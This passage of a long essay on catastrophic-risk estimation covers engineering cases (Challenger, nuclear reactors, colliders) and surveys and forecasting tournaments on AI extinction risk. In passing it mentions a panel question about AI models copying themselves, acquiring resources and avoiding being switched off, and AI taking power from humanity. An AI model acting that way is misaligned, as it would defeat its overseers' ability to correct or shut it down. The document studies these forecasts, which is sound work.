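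Engineers have also overestimated risk. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, General Electric calculated in the 1960s that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back was less than 5 per cent. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land did so, and all seven crews came home. The episode helped turn NASA against numerical risk analysis, which is partly why the Shuttle managers had so little of it.

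### The Reactor Safety Study

The best-known early estimate for nuclear power was based on far more serious work. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of about 60 people for three years, at a cost of $4 million. They used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and show what happens as each safety system works or fails. For each system they also drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could cause it.

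The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 for a core melt. According to the executive summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill that many in an American population centre.

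After complaints from Congress, the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain its stated margin of error was too small. The study had too little data and dealt poorly with single events that disable several safety systems at once. On the other hand, it did not account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

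In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figure as reliable, and withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimates that the study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12.

Ten weeks after the commission's announcement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. By January 2026, the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about one core-melt accident in that time. There have been three, counting Fukushima as one. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette,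 Maillart and Kröger, 2012) includes each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors in its upper count, which brings the total to five. The observed rate is between 1 in 6,900 and 1 in 4,100 per reactor-year, just inside the pessimistic end of the study's range.

This is weak evidence that the study was wrong. If the true average were one accident, three or more would still happen about 8 per cent of the time, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. The evidence against the consultancy's correction is stronger, because its rate was twelve times lower. If that rate applied to all the world's reactors, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 10,000.

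Benjamin and colleagues judge that only the Fukushima accident came from a kind of risk the analysts had taken into account. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that no model of the time included. Without those two, the accident rate is close to the study's prediction. The study seems to have done fairly well on the kinds of accident it modelled, but other kinds also happened.

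Such models may fail most on the worst accidents. Sornette and colleagues compared the standard predictions with a database of 99 nuclear incidents and accidents, and found that events costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times more frequent than predicted. In their data, events with ten times the damage were only about five times rarer. After Chernobyl the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent, but the proportion that became severe did not noticeably change. Sornette and colleagues suspect that the models miss cascades, in which each failure makes further damage possible. The usual analysis treats one reactor at a time, but the tsunami at Fukushima struck several at once. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that nearly all statistical studies of the accident record find that plant safety analysis underestimates the risk, although such studies include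 only a few very large accidents.

### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Unlike a reactor accident, an accident that destroyed the Earth would leave nobody to revise the risk figures. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical "strange matter". If strangelets were stable, carried a negative charge and could form in the collider, one might convert the nuclei around it into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) includes a summary of this scenario by the physicists Glashow and Wilson, who called the existence of strangelets conceivable but their creation at RHIC exceedingly unlikely.

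Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss the danger, but two groups also calculated limits on the risk from observations. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter, and stars do not explode as often as they would if strangelets were destroying them. Arnon Dar and colleagues concluded from the stars that the chance of a catastrophe in RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon to calculate several limits under different assumptions. The weakest was about 1 in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

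The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to this presentation. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues had said their limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but 50 million ten-year runs at that risk add up to one expected destruction of the Earth. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring language, tightened their weakest limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows for 60,000 expected deaths, and said they relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this scientifically adequate, but complained that Brookhaven, the laboratory that runs RHIC, made no effort to tell the public that the case for safety had changed.

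Like the limits drawn from human survival, these were only upper limits, and Kent did not think the real risk was anywhere near them. He objected that physicists had declared a limit low enough without comparing it to any standard. He calculated that consistency with the rules on radiation hazards would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

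Kent also looked into a figure from 1959, when a magazine reported that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent did not find this number, or any basis for deriving it, in the Los Alamos report on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

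The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider ran for about 25 years without causing a catastrophe. Using the formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to human survival, we can conclude from this record, with modest confidence, only that the annual risk was below about 1 in 11. The case for the collider's safety therefore still rests almost entirely on physics.

### When the argument may be flawed

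*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Whatever one thinks of the physics, the chance that somebody made a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

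P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance of each. A safety report gives only the risk if its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

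The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model applies it properly and that the calculations are correct. If each is 99.9 per cent, the chance of at least one flaw is about 0.3 per cent.

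If a report puts a risk at 30 per cent, a flaw in its argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. If the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, though it could be far higher. Any argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument can make a low estimate much more reassuring. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. The arguments must really be independent, which is hard to guarantee if the same physicists wrote both.

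The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. The overall figure depends heavily on it.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 |

The "one in a million" in the example is therefore not a measurement, and neither is the one in a billion it replaces. The formula is more useful for showing that a tiny figure is unsupported than for finding the right one. For example, a Shuttle manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, but allowed a 10 per cent chance that the reasoning was wrong and the risk was really 1 in 50, should have put the overall risk at about 1 in 500.

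### What risk analysis is good for

Lewis and colleagues called the study's method sound and recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use it more widely, to decide which faults deserved inspection and research. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below what experience had already shown. In a 1979 statement, the commission told its staff that they could use the figures to compare designs but not as the main basis for any decision.

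The accident at Three Mile Island soon vindicated this view. It combined a small coolant leak, an unplanned shutdown and human error, all of which the study had identified as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's priorities did not reflect this finding. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored much of the study's credibility, only months after the commission had disowned its estimate of the overall risk.

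NASA returned to the method after *Challenger*. Safie and Fuller, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, describe how the agency used it to plan inspections and choose which components to upgrade. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main causes, but fell by almost a factor of ten over the whole programme. At one point the risk rose by about 80 per cent, because more debris struck the Shuttle after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank.

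A ranking of hazards can be useful even when the total risk estimate is wrong, but only for the hazards it includes. The Reactor Safety Study concluded that earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, and an earthquake later started the accident at Fukushima.

### Risks without an accident history

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses *Challenger* in an argument about AI. It treats the lack of accident statistics for AI as a difference of degree, because the Shuttle's engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The difference is very large, since Feynman could draw on 2,900 rocket flights, 250,000 seconds of engine running and seals with visible damage, while nobody has comparable records for AI systems capable of taking power from humanity.

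The engineering record doesn't provide a standard correction either. Benjamin and colleagues found that the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes for the Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz, about three times for the American Atlas, and hardly any different for Delta, which replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. The biggest surprises came from a new design that its builders had rushed. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that risk models usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults. These cases are not a fair sample of all risk estimates, because low estimates that turn out to be right rarely lead to a public inquiry.

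The engineering cases are a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the extinction risk from a new technology at one in a billion, but they are much less informative about an estimate like Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. If his argument had a 10 per cent chance of being badly flawed, and the risk in that case were 20 per cent, the total would rise only to 6.5 per cent. If the risk in that case were 1 per cent, the total would fall to 4.6 per cent. The engineers' usual mistake was to leave out ways for things to go wrong, but a model of AI catastrophe could just as well leave out ways for people to recover, as the Reactor Safety Study left out ways for operators to recover.

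## What surveys and forecasting tournaments found

Most of the quoted figures between 1 and 10 per cent for extinction caused by AI come from asking groups of people, though a few come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes this estimate to Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" in general and changes the period to "this decade", which ends in a few years. With a survey or a tournament, readers can at least look up who answered and what they were asked.

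### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two leading conferences. In 2023 the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, a response rate of about 15 per cent. The 2023 figures are still the latest published, though Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon.

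All respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided a probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also answered one of three randomly chosen questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

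| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Most of the gap comes from people's preference for round numbers rather than from the wording of the questions. The share of people answering 10 per cent or more was only four points higher on the loss-of-control question, which was just enough to move the median from 5 to 10. With samples of this size, a four-point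 difference could well be chance.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent for the general extinction question. A journalist could therefore report the view of AI researchers as 5, 9, 10 or 16 per cent without misquoting anything.

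Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every human *task* by 2047, but didn't reach 50 per cent for every human *occupation* until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap of about 70 years.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, although AI changed enormously in between. This may reflect a stable opinion, or 5 per cent may just be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it. In a separate 2019 survey, 524 researchers answered a similar question, and their median was 2 per cent. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide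 to the truth. Their survey does show that worry about extinction is common among people who build AI, which some commentators had denied.

### The 2022 tournament

A survey respondent may spend only seconds on a question about extinction. To get more considered answers, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The 169 participants received background material, wrote out their reasons and argued in teams that included both groups.

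Since nobody could score the extinction forecasts in time, the organisers offered money for persuasive written arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. Rewarding these predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring, encourages people to understand views they don't share, but an accurate prediction of other people's opinions may have little to do with the truth.

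The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

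The intervals show how much the median might change if the institute recruited different people of the same kind, not how far it might be from the real risk. The experts' 3 per cent covers a narrower event than the 5 per cent in the AI Impacts survey, because the tournament's question had a deadline and left out futures in which people survive but have no power.

The experts put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The groups were proportionally closer on the chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then, which the experts put at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 9 per cent. The AI experts' median for extinction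 caused by AI was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030 (0.02 against 0.0001 per cent).

Medians hide most of the disagreement. titotal plotted the individual forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered, the highest estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly on that scale between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two were far below 1 in 1,000.

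The 100-billion-fold range exaggerates the practical disagreement because it depends on the two most extreme answers, and someone who says one in a trillion would probably act the same as someone who says one in a million. The experts' spread from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty matters more, because it includes estimates low enough that a person could reasonably ignore the risk and estimates high enough that it should take priority over almost everything else. Calling 3 per cent "the expert estimate" is misleading when so many experts gave answers far from it.

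The participants had months to argue and were paid to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A later check of their short-term forecasts also did not show which group to believe.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median graduate gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 per cent chance of extinction caused by AI. These answers were close to the experts'.

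In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten example probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first survey's estimate of total extinction risk was 750,000 times the follow-up's.

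The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. The format may matter because people mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and "1 in X" in settings like lotteries. A 0.1 per cent chance of extinction may sound small and a 1 in 1,000 chance alarming, although they are equal. The examples may have helped people understand very small probabilities, or led them to assume that the probability of extinction was one of them.

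Testing the two changes separately would be easy. Commenters on a forum suggested showing people the same rare events but asking for percentages, with lightning written as 0.0003 per cent, and showing them common events, such as rolling a five, but asking for "1 in X". An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team and that a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. In October 2025 Grace wrote in AI Impacts' defence of its survey that, to her knowledge, the effect had been observed only once. Nobody seems to have published a replication with experts.

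The lower answer is not clearly better, because anyone who puts the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million must think nuclear war, pandemics and AI together are less likely to cause extinction than Ord thinks asteroids are. Most of the graduates probably had no settled number in mind and took their sense of scale from the question.

The institute's employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be important. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median for AI by three orders of magnitude instead of nearly six, it would fall from 0.38 per cent to about 1 in 260,000.

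Grace doubts that the effect explains her respondents' 5 per cent. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. That argument works only if people have a definite belief before reading the question, and the graduates gave 5 per cent in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. Her other evidence is better. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to the others' or somewhat higher. If the effect explained the 5 per cent, we would expect their answers to be lower, because they had probably already come across comparisons with rare events. But people who think a lot about a danger often found it likely to begin with, which could have kept these researchers' answers high.

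### Bringing the two sides together

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design and carry out a study together. Each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it in April and May 2023. The institute published the results in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published them in 2025.

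The concerned group initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at about 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their final estimates as 20 and 0.12 per cent, so the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Karger told 80,000 Hours that the team had four possible explanations. One was that participants hadn't engaged seriously with each other's arguments, but he rejected this because each side largely understood the other's case by the end. Another was that they expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would soon show who was right. The team tested this by asking participants to forecast the answers to short-term questions and say how each answer would change their estimates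 of the long-term risk. Learning the answer to even the best of these questions would be expected to close only about 1 point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

One question was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1 per cent chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still far below the concerned group's estimate.

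Karger found more support for the remaining explanations, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term and different views of the world. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. This suggests that some of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is and how well governments respond to danger, and new facts about AI would not settle that part.

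The groups gave similar answers to some large questions. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically important areas by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing.

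The two groups differed by a factor of more than 160 on one question and by a third on another, so the same 22 people could appear sharply divided or nearly unanimous depending on the question. But the difference in timing affects what they would do, because a person who expects the danger to come centuries from now can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know more about it.

A much shorter event changed people's views more, though its audience was different. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people.

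The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from one range to the next. 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 2 of the 10 who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

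The experiment had no comparison group that heard a sceptic speak, so the result may show only that newcomers move towards the views of whichever speaker they hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. They also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and offered only one choice below 5 per cent, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 4 per cent.

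### A panel that answers repeatedly

A single survey can't show whether its results differ from earlier ones because opinions changed or because different people answered. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people get new questions every month. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

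In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' medians were 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100, according to insider.gr, a Greek news site summarising a Bloomberg article (2026). The superforecasters gave 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, and the experts put it at 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median hardly changed over four years of rapid progress in AI, while the gap between the two groups shrank from a factor of nearly six to about two. LEAP has a different and broader group of experts, so the smaller gap need not mean that any expert became less worried.

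The answers depended heavily on how fast people assumed AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be could therefore give overall estimates that differ by up to a factor of five, only because they disagree about the pace of progress.

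Individual panellists seem to revise their views slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

Even a careful organisation can misreport what its panel said. The institute at first announced that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone who was almost certain that this share would be 23 per cent would put the chance of most of the panel choosing "rapid" close to zero. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean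 that she has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Readers including titotal pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it in November 2025.

Other reports of a "10 per cent chance of catastrophe" are about much smaller events. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina's losses were above that second threshold.

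### Who chooses to answer

People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it, so surveys of people who work on AI safety give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a "summit on existential security" gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. titotal pointed out in the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that people who worry about AI's present harms, and doubt that human-level AI is near, often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was already 50 per cent before Soares spoke.

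Selection can also lower estimates. Someone who thought that advanced AI would probably be fatal might avoid a career building it, and Kestin and Soares suggest that this could bias surveys of AI researchers downwards. Superforecasters may habitually expect no dramatic change, which usually works for short-term questions but could make their estimates for 2100 too low. The results also tend to omit people who reject such probabilities altogether, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, and sceptics who would call extinction very unlikely but won't put a number on it.

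AI Impacts has done the most to measure self-selection among respondents. Its survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined because they were worried about extinction, or stayed away because they thought the subject silly. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about these effects, the median probability given for extinction or a similar outcome was still 5 per cent.

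This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5 per cent figure. It also means that people who barely remembered considering the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which gives little reason to trust the number more.

Some groups were also less likely than others to respond to the survey. AI Impacts found that women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, and they rated extinction or disempowerment as more likely. Twelve people told the researchers why they declined the 2024 survey, and two of them objected partly to what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

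About 85 per cent of the 20,000 people invited in 2023 did not answer, and a fairly small difference between them and the respondents would be enough to change the median estimate. Of the respondents, 58 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. If 48 per cent of the non-respondents would have said the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 per cent. It would probably not fall far, perhaps to 2 or 3 per cent, unless the non-respondents were much less worried than the respondents.

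## Whether skill at these forecasts can be tested

Comparing the superforecasters' and experts' records on questions whose answers are now known might show which group to trust about extinction, much as people judge election forecasters by past elections. This works only if skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

### Scoring rules

A single forecast is hard to grade. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance and the candidate loses, the forecaster may have judged badly or had bad luck. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, but calibration alone doesn't show skill. In a city where it rains one day in six, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 1 in 6 chance of rain every morning.

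Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60 per cent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it doesn't, and scores nearer zero are better.

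Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected Brier score is worse by (*q* − *p*)² than with a forecast of *p*. The table shows how much three errors each worsen the score on average.

| True chance | Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
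| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.082 |

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for forecasting a one-in-a-million risk at 1 per cent is only a hundredth of the penalty for saying 60 per cent when the true probability is 50. The log score penalises that exaggeration more heavily, but its expected penalty for the opposite error, forecasting a 1 per cent risk at one in a million, is about eight times as large. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score, which no later forecasts can offset.

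Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range, which would inflate estimates of AI risk. But a forecaster who thinks 1 per cent and one in a million are equally plausible gets the best expected score, under either rule, by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent. That is also the right probability to bet on, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean was right in the biased coin game. It looks inflated only if a reader mistakes it for the middle of the forecaster's range.

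### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a stronger argument against relying on track records. It compares two hypothetical forecasters, F and G. F reports the true probability of every event. G does the same, except that it reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. They forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

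These numbers are so large because G's habit affects only one event in a hundred. On those events, G's expected score is worse by roughly 0.01 under the log rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule, so the average gaps over all events are about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck moves a single score far more than this. Its variance is about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a random error of about √(0.1/*N*). This error is about a third of the gap in log scores after a hundred million forecasts, and about a third of the gap in Brier scores after a trillion.

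The calculation is a sound rough guide, but its assumptions are very unfavourable to the test. If F and G answered the *same* questions, they would get identical scores on 99 out of 100, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. The test would then need roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would have a true probability below 1 per cent.

Those 1,000 are the only questions that matter, so a sensible test would leave out the rest. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the probability of that result would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 per cent. A rival who gave each event one chance in a million would have been almost certain of that result, so it is about 20 times more likely under the rival's forecasts. A few hundred well-chosen questions could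 therefore detect systematic overestimation of such risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable".

The questions must be independent, which is hard to arrange. Three hundred questions about the effects of a war that never breaks out are closer to one question than to 300. Smaller forecasts also need more questions to test. If none of the events happens, the number required is about three divided by the forecast probability. Repeated forecasts of 3 per cent, the experts' median for extinction from AI, would look too high after about 100 questions, and repeated forecasts of 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median, after about 800. Showing that someone's forecasts of 1 in 100,000 are too high would take about 300,000 questions.

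### How far skill carries over

Even a forecaster who passed this test would have shown skill only at predicting the kind of rare event in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because forecasting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing. The reference-class problem therefore applies to a forecaster's record as well as to the event being forecast.

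Forecasting skill lasts on ordinary political questions. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes four years of forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the organisers named the top 2 per cent of their forecasters superforecasters. If these forecasters had just been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average, but they stayed accurate year after year. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also treats forecasting skill as a stable trait.

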